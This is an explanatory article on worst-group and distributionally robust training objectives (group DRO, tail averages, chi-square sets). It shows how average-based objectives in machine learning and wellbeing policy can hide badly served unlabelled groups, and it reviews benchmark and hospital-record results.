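# Worst-Group and Distributionally Robust Objectives as Safeguards for Hidden Groups

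## How can a good average hide a group that is doing badly?

Worst-case objectives are rules for choosing a machine learning model or a public policy by its results for the people it serves worst. The more common average objective is to minimize the mean loss or maximize the mean wellbeing of everyone concerned. Averages are popular because they are easy to compute and count each person once. But a small group can do badly while the average improves, and this is hardest to notice when nobody has recorded who belongs to the group. Many proposed remedies are forms of distributionally robust optimization (DRO), which means choosing the model or policy with the best result under the worst distribution in a stated set. A distribution here is, roughly, one possible make-up of the population.

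### What an average counts

In machine learning, the loss is a number that measures how wrong a model is on one example. It may be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, or the squared difference between a forecast and the true value. Developers usually train a model by adjusting it to make its mean loss over the training examples as low as they can, which is called empirical risk minimization (ERM).

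Governments also use averages. One way to judge a policy, meaning a rule that decides who receives which treatment, service or response, is to ask people how their lives are going. The OECD (2025), an organization of mostly high-income countries, advises statistical offices to ask "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" and to record answers on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 10 (completely). Under an average objective, the best policy is the one with the highest mean score.

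How much either average reveals about a particular group depends on the group's size. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, work this out for services such as speech recognition, where a system can be very accurate overall and still make many errors on minority accents. They treat the population as a mixture of groups. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the groups' shares of the population, and R₁, R₂ and so on are their mean losses, then the mean loss of the whole population is

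R = p₁R₁ + p₂R₂ + … + p_K R_K

The average loss, R, weights each group's mean loss by the group's share of the population. Cutting the mean loss of a group with 95% of the population by one point lowers R by 0.95, while the same cut for a group with 5% lowers it by 0.05. A developer who can help only one of these groups, and who looks only at R, will choose the small group only if its improvement is more than 19 times as large. This can leave a small group with a high loss even though the average is low, which Hashimoto and colleagues call "representation disparity".

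The formula holds whether or not anyone knows who is in which group. A group label is a recorded attribute, such as sex or age in a medical file, that identifies which group a person or data point belongs to. A hidden group consists of people who share a bad outcome but have no label in the data marking them as a group. Speakers with a particular accent are often a hidden group, since many online services never ask for demographic information.

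### A change that an average approves

Suppose a policy affects 1,000 people. Life satisfaction rises from 6.0 to 6.3 for 950 of them. For the other 50, who have no label identifying them as a group, it falls from 7.0 to 5.0.

| | People | Before | After | Change in total points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 950 | 6.0 | 6.3 | +285 |
| Hidden group | 50 | 7.0 | 5.0 | −100 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 6.05 | 6.235 | +185 |

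The mean rises from 6.05 to 6.235, so the change counts as an improvement under an average objective. The majority gains 285 points in total, so the mean would still rise if each of the 50 lost almost 5.7 points and ended up at about 1.3. One person in twenty is a realistic size for a group in trouble. According to the Office for National Statistics in *Beyond GDP insights* (2026), 4.9% of UK adults reported low life satisfaction in the last quarter of 2025.

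Official guidance uses much the same arithmetic. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021), written for UK officials who assess spending proposals, values a one-point change in one person's life satisfaction for one year (a "WELLBY") at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with equal weight for gains and losses of the same size. On that basis, the change in the example is worth about £2.4 million for every year it lasts. The UK government's *Green Book* (2026), the main manual on appraisal, also tells officials to consider how benefits and costs fall on different groups, particularly those with characteristics that equality law protects. This helps if the 50 are, say, mostly disabled people and somebody checks, but not if they share a trait that no official has thought to record.

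Publishing more than the mean can still leave a group that is doing badly hidden. The OECD recommends also reporting the spread of scores and the percentage of people at 4 or below. If everyone in the example sits exactly at their group's score, nobody is at 4 or below at any point. The standard deviation rises from 0.22 to 0.28, and the ratio of the top fifth's mean to the bottom fifth's rises from 1.04 to 1.05. An analyst would have little reason to look further, and the change would be even harder to see in a real survey, where people differ far more to begin with.

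The change also passes under a mild preference for equality. Layard and Oparina (2026), in *What is the public's social welfare function?*, surveyed 2,068 people in the UK and found that the median respondent valued a one-point gain for the least satisfied about twice as much as one for the most satisfied. This is roughly equivalent to adding up the square roots of people's scores instead of the scores themselves. In the example, that total rises from 2,459 to 2,496, because square roots give a point at 5 only about 18% more weight than a point at 7, and the winners outnumber the losers by 19 to 1.

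### Accuracy as a welfare function

In *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, Rosenfeld and Xu (2026) argue that the errors of a classifier and the life satisfaction of citizens have the same form once the data points are people. They start from the social welfare function, a formula economists use to score a state of society by how well each person in it fares. In their version, welfare is the population average of w × u, where u is a person's utility under the policy and w is a weight that a planner chooses for that person.

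Now suppose the policy is to give each person the model's prediction. Let u be 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and set every weight to 1. The formula then gives the model's accuracy, which is the share of people for whom its prediction is correct. A developer who maximizes accuracy has therefore taken the position, perhaps without noticing, that a correct prediction is worth the same to everyone and that it does not matter who gets the errors.

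Rosenfeld and Xu illustrate this with a school that trains a model to predict which students would pass their exit exam if given extra help. Maximizing accuracy here corresponds to maximizing the number of successes, regardless of who receives the help or how much passing is worth to each student. If that value, v, differs between students, each correct prediction should count for v instead of 1, and a different model may be best. Accuracy therefore has the form of a welfare function, but whether accurate predictions improve anyone's life depends on what people and institutions do with them.

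A simple sum of welfare ignores how welfare is distributed. In an extreme case from *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026), the sum is the same whether half the people have 1 and half have 0 or everyone has 0.5. A much stricter test is "uplift", which *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (2025) defines as an improvement for every type of person who uses a system, compared with doing the task alone. The policy in the example would fail an analogous test, but nobody can apply such a test without knowing the types.

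### Outweighed groups and unlabelled groups

An average can hide a group's poor results even when every example is labeled with its group. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained standard neural networks on three datasets labeled this way. One consists of bird photographs. Most of the waterbirds appear against water and most of the landbirds against land, so a network can do well by using the background. The table shows accuracy on new examples after ordinary training, which minimizes average loss. Worst-group accuracy is accuracy on the group where the model is least accurate.

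| Task | Smallest group in training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | 56 of 4,795 | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Blond or dark hair | 1,387 of 162,770 | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| Does one sentence follow from, contradict or leave open another? | 1,521 of 206,175 | 82.5% | 65.7% |

On the hair task, the networks were right about 95% of the time overall but did worse than a coin toss on one group. The group's small share of the data is only part of the explanation. These networks were large enough to fit nearly every training example in every group, and the gap appeared on new examples. When Sagawa and colleagues constrained the bird network so that it could no longer fit everything, training for average performance produced a gap on the training pictures too, with accuracy of 97.6% overall and 35.7% in the worst group.

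When data has group labels, anyone can find a performance gap between groups by scoring each group separately. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study that scored AI models separately for each country and found that they correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday US culture and 12% of those about Ethiopian culture.

A good average can hide a badly served group that no recorded label identifies. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, trained a model to recognize enlarged hearts in chest X-rays and tested it on 22,281 images. Its accuracy was 0.87, even though it detected only 47% of the enlarged hearts, a labelled group, because normal hearts were far more common. Across groups defined by recorded attributes, such as age, race or the direction of the X-ray beam, accuracy ranged from 0.80 to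 0.94. The range was wider, from 0.61 to 0.92, across 15 clusters that an algorithm formed by grouping similar images without using those attributes.

Part of this wider range reflects the condition's prevalence, which varied from 8% to 61% across clusters. But the clusters also differed more on a measure that does not depend on prevalence, the probability that the model ranks an image with the condition above one without it. This ranged from 0.67 to 0.89 across clusters, compared with 0.82 to 0.88 across the recorded groups. The dataset was unusually well annotated, with more than 80 recorded factors. Bissoto and colleagues cite a review of medical AI devices approved in the United States, which found that race or ethnicity was reported for fewer than 4% of devices and socioeconomic factors for fewer than 1%. Researchers call such unrecognized subsets hidden stratification, and *Long-Tail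 Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model whose high overall accuracy masks a consistent failure to detect a rare but aggressive cancer.

A good average can also hide chatbot users who get worse answers. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) had a model translate real Chinese requests into English at different levels of fluency, and gave 5,000 of the results to 34 language models. Less fluent requests got worse answers. A one-point improvement in a single aspect of fluency, on a four-point scale, raised the quality of the answer by 0.04 to 0.14 points out of five. These effects are small, and the grader was a language model that agreed only moderately with human judges. Still, requests aren't labeled with the writer's command of English, so a provider that tracks only average quality would miss the pattern.

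Averages for labelled groups can still hide a group that is doing badly if its members are spread across them. Suppose the data in the running example record which half of a city each person lives in, and the 50 people who lose are split evenly between the halves. Each half then contains 475 people who gain and 25 who lose. The mean in each rises from 6.05 to 6.235, so both halves appear to be better off.

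People whom a service fails may leave it, and then the average no longer includes them. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated a classifier that started out about equally accurate for two groups of 1,000 users. In each round, users quit at a rate equal to the model's error rate for their group, new users arrived, and the model retrained on the current users. Small random differences grew, and after 500 rounds one group had almost no data left and the model performed badly for it.

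### Three objectives

Under the average objective, the best model or policy is the one with the best mean result over everyone. Under group DRO, it is the one whose worst-off labelled group does best. Under a tail-average objective, it is the one with the best mean outcome for the worst-off share α of people, whoever they are. This mean is also called conditional value at risk (CVaR).

In the running example, group DRO would reject the change if a label identified the 50 people, but approve it if the only label were which half of the city each person lived in. The tail average for the worst-off 5% falls from 6.0 to 5.0, so that objective would reject the change without any labels. But the example gives everyone's score both with and without the policy. A developer can compare a model's prediction with the right answer, but nobody can observe how the same person would have fared under the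 other policy. This leaves open whether group DRO and the tail average still protect people when the target is their wellbeing.

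## What does training for the worst labelled group achieve?

Group DRO trains a model to minimise its mean loss on the labelled group where that loss is highest. In 2019 Sagawa and colleagues found a reliable way to do this with neural networks that raised worst-group accuracy by a wide margin on three benchmarks. A later test on hospital records was much less encouraging.

### Why the worst mixture is a single group

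Write θ for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and R_g(θ) for the model's mean loss on group g. With m groups, group DRO looks for the θ that solves

min over θ of max over q of [ q₁R₁(θ) + q₂R₂(θ) + … + q_m R_m(θ) ]

The sum has the same form as the average loss, which weights each group by its actual share of the population. Here the weights q can be any non-negative numbers that add up to 1, so the uncertainty set contains every population that combines the same groups in some proportion.

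The worst of these populations always consists of one group, because a weighted average can't be higher than the highest number in it. Suppose three groups have mean losses of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. An equal mixture has a loss of 0.3. A mixture with 80% of its weight on the third group and 10% on each of the others has a loss of 0.51, and moving the remaining weight to the third group brings it to 0.6. The objective is therefore the same as

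min over θ of max over g of R_g(θ)

The worst-group objective doesn't depend on the groups' sizes, so a developer who can help a group that makes up either 95% of the population or 5% of it will help whichever group has the higher loss.

This uncertainty set is deliberately limited to mixtures of the known groups. Sagawa and colleagues point out that training a model against every distribution within some distance of the data may optimize it for populations that will never exist. Mixtures of known groups are more realistic, but the make-up of each group stays fixed, so the objective offers no specific protection to a smaller group inside a labelled one.

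### The training algorithm

An earlier algorithm for group DRO picked out the group with the highest loss at every step, which Sagawa and colleagues found could be unstable. Theirs keeps a weight for every group and changes the weights gradually. Each step has four parts:

1. Pick a group at random, with equal chances for all groups, and then pick a training example from it.
2. Compute the model's loss ℓ on that example and multiply the group's weight by exp(ηℓ), where η is a small positive number called the step size.
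3. Rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Adjust the model's parameters to reduce the loss on the example, with a larger adjustment if the group's weight is larger.

Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.2 and 1.0. If every round includes both groups, η is 0.1 and the losses stay the same, the second group's weight grows from 0.5 to 0.69 after ten rounds and 0.98 after fifty. In real training, the second group's weight grows more slowly as the model improves on that group, and it starts to shrink if the first group comes to have the higher loss.

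Sagawa and colleagues proved that the method works when the loss is convex in the parameters (roughly, bowl-shaped). In that case, the expected gap between the worst-group loss it reaches after T steps and the lowest possible one has an upper bound proportional to 1/√T, so four times as many steps halve the bound. Neural network losses are not convex, so the evidence that the method works for neural networks is experimental. Training with the method took less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

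The weights can also collapse onto a single hard group when the step size is large and the dataset is small, according to *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026), a study of CT scans. One of the groups in that study, women with squamous cell carcinoma (a type of lung cancer), had only five training examples. To counter the collapse, the study adds a penalty that pulls the weights back towards equality.

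### Three benchmarks

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on the three tasks where average training had produced large gaps. They defined each group by the correct label and an attribute that usually goes with that label but has no real bearing on it.

Waterbirds contains photographs of birds pasted onto new backgrounds, so that 95% of waterbirds in the training data appear against water and 95% of landbirds against land. The smallest of its four groups contains the 56 waterbirds on land. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, grouped by hair color and gender, and its smallest group is blond men. MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the model must decide how the second relates to the first. Words such as "never" and "nobody" are common in contradictions, so a model can learn to rely on them. The smallest of the six groups contains pairs in which the second sentence follows from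 the first but includes such a word.

The table shows worst-group accuracy on new examples. The networks in the last two columns stopped training early, after one pass through the pictures or three through the sentences. Those in the other columns trained for 20 to 300 passes.

| Dataset | Average training | Group DRO | Average training, stopped early | Group DRO, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
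| Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

Group DRO with early stopping more than doubled the worst group's accuracy on CelebA. Compared with full-length training on the average loss, it reduced average accuracy by about one to four points, to 93.2% on Waterbirds, 91.8% on CelebA and 81.4% on MultiNLI. Group DRO alone barely changed the worst group's accuracy on two of the three datasets, and early stopping alone made it far worse on both image tasks.

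### Why regularization matters

The networks could fit nearly every training example, so their training loss ended up close to zero on every group, whichever objective they trained on. Such a model is nearly optimal for both the average and the worst group, and the group weights then barely change. The failures appear only on new examples, where a network that has memorized 56 unusual birds may still rely on the background to classify the next one. Waterbirds is a partial exception, since group DRO raised accuracy there by 17 points even without early stopping.

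Regularization limits how closely a model can fit its training data, for example by stopping training early or by adding a penalty for large parameters, λ‖θ‖², to the loss. Sagawa and colleagues raised λ from its usual value of 0.0001 to 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA, so the networks could no longer get every training example right. The objective then determined which groups the remaining errors fell in. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy on the training pictures was 40.4% with average training and 93.4% with group DRO. On new pictures, it was 37.8% and 86.7% respectively. The penalty did not help on MultiNLI, where only early stopping worked.

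Even with a strong penalty, small groups did worse on new examples than in training. On Waterbirds, accuracy fell by 15.4 points between training and test for the smallest group and by 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added a size adjustment, C/√n, to each group's training loss, where n is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant the developer chooses. With C = 2, a group of 56 gets an extra 0.27 and a group of 3,000 gets 0.04, so the small group counts as the worst-off until its training loss is 0.23 lower than the large group's. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA and from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds, where average accuracy fell by about three points. When C was too high, the larger groups on Waterbirds began to do worse instead.

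Choosing λ, C and the stopping point well also requires labelled data. Sagawa and colleagues chose the settings with the highest worst-group accuracy on separate validation data, and for Waterbirds they built a validation set in which each kind of bird appeared equally often on land and water. They note that the choice would be harder and noisier with validation data as skewed as the training data, which is what most developers have.

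### Group DRO and reweighted data

A simpler way to help small groups is to give their examples more weight and then minimize the average loss as usual. Sagawa and colleagues compared group DRO with a version of this method that gives every group the same total weight, tuning both over the same range of penalties and stopping points.

| Dataset | Average training | Equal group weights | Group DRO |
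|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

On the image tasks, weighting the groups equally achieved most of the improvement in worst-group accuracy. On MultiNLI, it did slightly worse than average training, because some groups are harder to fit than others and equal weights don't adjust for this.

Other weights might have done better. Słowik and Bottou (2022), in *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing*, proved that for every group DRO solution, some weighting of the groups makes the average loss flat at that solution. The result requires a finite number of groups, each with a mean loss that varies smoothly with the parameters. At a group DRO solution, no small change to the parameters can reduce every group's loss at once, because it would also reduce the highest one. The slopes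 of the groups' losses therefore cancel out under some set of weights, which makes the weighted average loss flat. A version of the result covers infinitely many distributions, provided that almost all their probability lies within a common bounded region.

If the loss is convex, a flat point is always a minimum, so average training on the right mixture finds the same solution as group DRO. Without convexity, this can fail. In an example from Słowik and Bottou, a model has a single parameter, w, and its losses on two groups are tanh(1 + w) and tanh(1 − w), plus a negligible term. (The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1.) The worst-group loss is lowest at w = 0, where both losses are 0.76. At w = 1 the losses are 0.96 and 0, so the average falls to 0.48. Training on an equal mixture therefore moves w away from 0 and helps one group at the other's expense. No other mixture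 has a minimum at w = 0 either. Słowik and Bottou suspect that very large networks often avoid this problem, but say a definite answer needs more evidence.

The right weights also depend on the solution, so a developer can't know them before training. Sagawa and colleagues argue that finding them is no easier than solving the group DRO problem. The practical gap between reweighting and group DRO may still be small. Słowik and Bottou cite an experiment in which simple rebalancing of the data helped the worst group as much as regularized group DRO did.

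Słowik and Bottou's more important warning concerns groups that are hard to predict for. Suppose one group's photographs come from bad cameras, so that even a model trained only on them has a loss of 0.5, while the best possible loss for everyone else is 0.1. Plain group DRO would let everyone else's loss rise to 0.49 to cut the first group's from 0.51 to 0.50. Słowik and Bottou suggest subtracting from each group's loss the lowest loss that a model could achieve for that group alone. The first group would then be at its best possible loss, while everyone else would be 0.39 above theirs, so training would prioritise everyone else. They also advise developers to check these best possible losses before using group DRO. If one of them is unacceptable, group DRO can't fix it, and the developer should find out why the model does so badly on that group.

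### A test on health records

Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, tested these methods on data not designed to contain a misleading shortcut. They trained models for five prediction tasks using three databases of patient records. The largest, from Stanford's hospitals, covered 212,140 patients, and the models predicted at admission whether a patient would die in hospital, stay for a week or more, or return within 30 days of discharge. The other two databases covered 21,139 and 30,680 intensive care patients, and for these the models predicted only deaths in hospital.

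The groups were based on age, sex, or race and ethnicity. For each, Pfohl and colleagues compared ordinary training on all patients with several alternatives:

- a separate model for each group
- training batches with equal numbers from each group
- choosing the stopping point and other settings by the worst group's results
- five versions of group DRO, including two with adjustments for group size

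The ordinary model of hospital deaths at Stanford left clear room for improvement. Its probability of ranking a patient who died as higher-risk than one who survived was 0.85 for women and 0.78 for men. It was 0.89 for patients aged 30 to 44 but only 0.73 for those under 30 and those 75 and over.

With few exceptions, no method did better than ordinary training for any group of patients. The exceptions were mostly small gains in calibration, the match between predicted and actual risks. Equal batches cut the average calibration error for Black patients from 0.65 to 0.30 percentage points, and group DRO achieved a similar reduction for the oldest patients. But group DRO also made predictions worse when the groups were age bands, especially for younger patients. For readmissions, and for deaths in both intensive care databases, ordinary training was at least as good throughout. The simpler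 alternatives typically did better than group DRO.

Group DRO may still be useful in medicine. Pfohl and colleagues used large datasets and flexible models, and they acknowledge that the methods might help more with small datasets or when one group is extremely rare. Some groups had so few deaths that the study could have missed real improvements. The study also divided patients by one attribute at a time, so it could have missed problems in hidden groups or in combinations such as older Black women. Pfohl and colleagues add that their results don't show that ordinary training is good enough for fair care.

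### What reweighting cannot supply

The contrast with the benchmarks is probably due to the information in the data. A photograph of a waterbird on land shows the bird as well as the background, so a network can do better by relying on the bird instead. A hospital record may contain nothing that would improve the prediction for a particular group.

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, make this precise by splitting a group's expected error into three parts:

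error = noise + bias + variance

Bias is error from using a type of model that does not suit the group, such as a straight line fitted to a curve. Variance is error that comes from the model's dependence on the particular sample of training data, and it tends to be larger for small groups. Noise is the error that even the best possible model would make, because people with identical recorded characteristics have different outcomes.

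Reweighting can change which group a limited model fits best, but it can't reduce noise. Suppose some patients in a group have identical records, and 30% of them die while 70% survive. A model that gives them all the same answer will be wrong at least 30% of the time. Counting each of these patients 100 times multiplies the penalty for either answer by 100, so the best answer and its error rate stay the same. Recording the result of a blood test that separates the patients who die from those who survive could reduce the error. Chen and colleagues proved that when noise differs between two groups, a model can have the same expected error on both only if it has more information or does worse than the best possible model.

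Adding more patients reduces a different part of a model's error than recording more facts about each patient. Chen and colleagues model a group's error as αn^(−β) + δ, where n is the number of training examples and α, β and δ are constants that depend on the group and the learning method. More examples shrink the first term but not δ, which includes all the noise. Developers can reduce the noise only by measuring new variables. To help identify which variables are missing, Chen and colleagues suggest looking for clusters of people in which the error gap between groups is widest.

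Pfohl and colleagues draw on this work in their recommendations. They conclude that a hospital that wants better predictions for a particular group may need records from more people in that group or additional measurements that make the outcome easier to predict.

### Shifts within groups

Group DRO also assumes that a group's training examples are representative of the people or objects the model will later be used on, which is doubtful for a group of only 56 birds. Group-conditional DRO, a 2021 method described in *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), relaxes this assumption by weighting individual examples within each group as well as the groups themselves.

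In 2025, two teams also allowed the examples themselves to change. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) adds a step to the usual algorithm. Before updating the weights, the algorithm shifts the network's internal representation of each example in the direction that increases the loss, by up to ε/√n, where n is again the size of the group and ε is a constant. The method therefore allows more uncertainty for smaller groups.

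To test it, Jo and colleagues changed the smallest group between training and testing. On CelebA, none of the blond men wore glasses in the training pictures, and all of them did in the test pictures. Worst-group accuracy was 59.8% for group DRO and 72.1% for the new method, compared with 89.3% and 90.4% on the original data. On Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land were all waterfowl in training and all seabirds in the test, and the new method's advantage was smaller, with 93.7% against 91.7% for group DRO. Both scores were higher than on the original Waterbirds, which was found to label three species of landbird as waterbirds. With corrected labels, group DRO scored 94.1% on the original task, so part of the error that researchers had been trying to remove came from wrong labels.

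*Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (Konti, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar idea on income data for 47,621 people, grouped by combination of race and income. Education levels were evenly spread in the training data but not in the test data. Worst-group accuracy was 8% with average training, 56% with group DRO and 61% with the new method. The margins of error were 4 points for group DRO and 6 for the new method, so the new method's advantage is uncertain. A robust method that did not use the group labels reached only 3%.

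Researchers still use group DRO, sometimes with groups that have little to do with demographics. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) groups patients by which medical tests they have had. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) groups a language model's training problems by how often the model solves them, and regroups them as it improves. In both cases, a developer can work out the groups from available information, which is impossible when the data doesn't record the trait that the badly served people share.

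## Can an objective protect groups that nobody has labelled?

An objective can protect unlabelled groups if they are large enough. The developer chooses a protected share α, the smallest fraction of the population that the objective is meant to protect, and optimizes for the worst-off α of people. The calculation uses no group labels, so it is useful where the law prohibits them or nobody thought to record them. For example, Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020) point out in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* that US lenders may not ask loan applicants about race except to show that they comply with anti-discrimination rules.

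### The tail average

One way to find the tail average is to rank people by wellbeing and take the mean score of the bottom share α. This equals the ordinary mean when α = 1 and approaches the worst-off person's score as α approaches 0. For a model's loss, where high numbers are bad, the tail average is the mean of the highest losses.

The worst-off people change whenever the policy changes, which makes ranking awkward as part of an optimization. Fan, Qi and Xu (2026), in *Policy Learning with α-Expected Welfare*, avoid it with an equivalent formula, known as the dual:

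W_α = max over η of [ η + (1/α) × mean of min(Y − η, 0) ]

Here Y is a person's wellbeing and η is a threshold. People above the threshold contribute nothing, and people below it contribute their shortfall. The best η is the score at the upper edge of the worst-off α, so maximizing over η finds the right people without a ranking. The version for losses is a mirror image:

CVaR_α = min over η of [ η + (1/α) × mean of max(ℓ − η, 0) ]

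A developer can minimize this expression over the model's parameters and η together. If the loss is convex in the parameters, the combined problem is also convex.

The tail average is also a form of DRO. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, describe its uncertainty set as containing every distribution that could be a subpopulation with a share of at least α. These are the distributions that give nobody more than 1/α times their ordinary weight. With α = 5%, the worst such distribution gives each of the worst-off 5% twenty times their ordinary weight and everyone else none.

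### Why the guarantee needs no labels

Take any group that makes up at least a share α of the population.

1. Pick out the group's own worst-off members, just enough of them to make up a share α of the whole population. Their mean wellbeing is no higher than the group's.
2. The worst-off α of the whole population have a mean no higher than that of any other set of the same size, including the set from step 1.
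3. The tail average is therefore no higher than the group's mean.

This holds at once for every group that is large enough, whether or not its members have anything in common. The group could be speakers with a particular accent, people with an undiagnosed illness or people who share no trait. If the tail average is 5.65, every group with a share of α or more has a mean of at least 5.65. That floor may still be low, and maximizing the tail average raises it only as far as the available policies allow.

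Small groups get some protection in combination. *Fairness in Survival Analysis with Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) notes that, for prediction models, its guarantee also covers any union of groups whose shares add up to at least α. With α = 5%, two accents with 3% of speakers each have a combined mean loss no higher than the tail average, but one of them alone could have a higher loss. If losses can't be negative, a group with a smaller share p has a mean loss of at most α/p times the tail average, so the limit for a group half the protected size is twice the tail average. Ordinary average training gives a similar limit, but for a group with a 5% share it is 20 times the average loss.

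### Choosing the protected share

In the running example, 950 people start at 6.0 and 50 at 7.0, so the tail average before the change is 6.0 for any α up to 95%. Afterwards the 950 are at 6.3 and the 50 at 5.0. With η at 6.3, 5% of people fall short by 1.3 points, which is 0.065 points per head of the whole population. For any α of 5% or more, the tail average after the change is therefore

6.3 − 0.065/α

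The tail average is below 6.0 only if α is below 0.065/0.3, or about 22%. A planner who protects the worst-off 20% would reject the change because their average falls to 5.975, while one who protects the worst-off 25% would approve it because that group's average rises to 6.04.

An α between 5% and 22% leads to the right decision here, but it doesn't guarantee anything about the 50 people, who are only 5% of the population. Suppose they had ended up at 5.8 instead of 5.0. With α = 10%, the tail average would be 6.05 and the change would pass, even though it leaves them below the previous floor of 6.0. With α = 5%, the tail average would be 5.8 and the change would fail.

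The tail average also depends on where people end up, not on how much they lose. If the 50 had fallen from 7.0 to 6.1, the tail average would have risen at every α, even though each of them would still have lost 0.9 points.

Since nobody knows the size of a hidden group, developers must set α by judgement or trial. *Just Train Twice* (2021), a study of training without group labels, treats α as a setting to tune. Duchi and Namkoong call the right choice of uncertainty set an open question and suggest two rules of thumb. One is to sort the data by outcome, cut it into five equal parts, and choose the settings that do best on the worst part. The other is to collect a small sample from one group known to do badly and tune on it, hoping the model will also do well for other groups of similar size. Neither method guarantees good performance for groups that differ from the ones used in tuning.

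### The chi-square version

Hashimoto and colleagues used a different uncertainty set in 2018, partly because it was easy to optimize and partly because it did better in their experiments than similar alternatives. It relies on the chi-square divergence, which measures how far a distribution Q departs from the actual population P:

D(Q‖P) = mean over P of (w − 1)²

Here w is the factor by which Q changes a person's weight. The set contains every distribution with a divergence of at most r, the radius. This limits total reweighting without separately capping each person's weight, so a few people with very high losses can get more than 1/α times their ordinary weight.

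A group is itself a distribution, one that gives weight only to its own members. Hashimoto and colleagues proved that a group with share α lies within a radius of (1/α − 1)² of the whole population. The highest mean loss over the uncertainty set can't be lower than the mean loss of a distribution inside it, so

R_k ≤ R_DRO(r), with r = (1/α − 1)²

where R_k is the mean loss of group k and R_DRO(r) is the worst mean loss within the radius. A developer who sets α no higher than the share of the smallest group therefore has an upper limit on every group's loss. The dual is

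R_DRO(r) = min over η of [ η + C × √(mean of max(ℓ − η, 0)²) ]

As with the tail average, people whose loss is below η contribute nothing. Squaring the excess gives the largest losses the most weight. To train a model, a developer fixes η, reduces the mean squared excess with the usual training algorithm, and repeats this for other values of η. If the loss is convex, a binary search finds the best η.

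### A smaller radius is enough

Hashimoto and colleagues print the constant C = √(1 + 2(1/α − 1)²), which doesn't fit their own definition of the divergence. The weights w average to 1, so their squares average to 1 + r when the divergence is r. The correct constant is therefore √(1 + r), which equals √(1 + (1/α − 1)²), the value Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) give in *DORO*. The extra 2 belongs to a formula of Duchi and Namkoong, who define the divergence with a factor of ½ in front. Hashimoto and colleagues' definition lacks that factor, so the printed constant doubles the radius. The bound remains valid but is more pessimistic than necessary.

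The radius is also larger than necessary. For a group with share α, the weight w is at most 1/α. Since the mean of w is 1, the mean of w² is at most 1/α, and the divergence is at most 1/α − 1. A radius of 1/α − 1 is therefore enough, and C becomes 1/√α. No smaller radius would work for every group, because a group whose data never overlap with anyone else's has a divergence of exactly 1/α − 1.

For α = 5%, the necessary radius is 19, but the published one is 361. A radius of 361 covers every group with a share of at least 1/362, or about 0.3%, and the printed constant halves that minimum again. A developer who uses the published radius to protect groups of 5% is therefore optimizing for much smaller groups.

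For α above one half, the published radius is too small instead. This rarely matters, since the smallest of several separate groups never makes up more than half the population. *Contextures* (2025) restates the result and requires the smallest group to make up at most 1/e of the population, or about 37%.

Even with the smaller radius, the chi-square version is at least as cautious as the tail average, because its uncertainty set contains every distribution in the tail average's set, plus others. The table applies both to the running example. Each entry is the worst-case mean wellbeing after the change, which was 6.00 in every case before the change.

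| Protected share α | Tail average | Chi-square, radius 1/α − 1 | Chi-square, radius (1/α − 1)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 10% | 5.65 | 5.39 | 5.00 |
| 20% | 5.98 | 5.67 | 5.10 |
| 25% | 6.04 | 5.74 | 5.39 |
| 50% | 6.17 | 5.95 | 5.95 |

A planner using a radius of 1/α − 1 would reject the change for any α below about 59%, while one using the tail average would reject it only below 22%. The same α can therefore lead to opposite decisions.

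### When the bound is tight

The bound works best when people in the same group have similar losses and the groups differ from each other. In the running example, all 50 people have a loss of 5.0, so the tail average for α = 5% equals their mean. Duchi and Namkoong give a case in which the method finds the best model for the worst group without group labels. Suppose 95% of data points scatter around 0 and 5% scatter around 1 with the same spread, and the task is to pick one number close to all of them. Average training gives 0.05. As α shrinks towards 0, the tail-average solution moves to 0.5, halfway between the groups.

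The bound is loose when a group that does well on average has some members with very high losses. Those members can fill the worst-off fraction α, and training then focuses on reducing their losses instead of those of the group that does badly as a whole.

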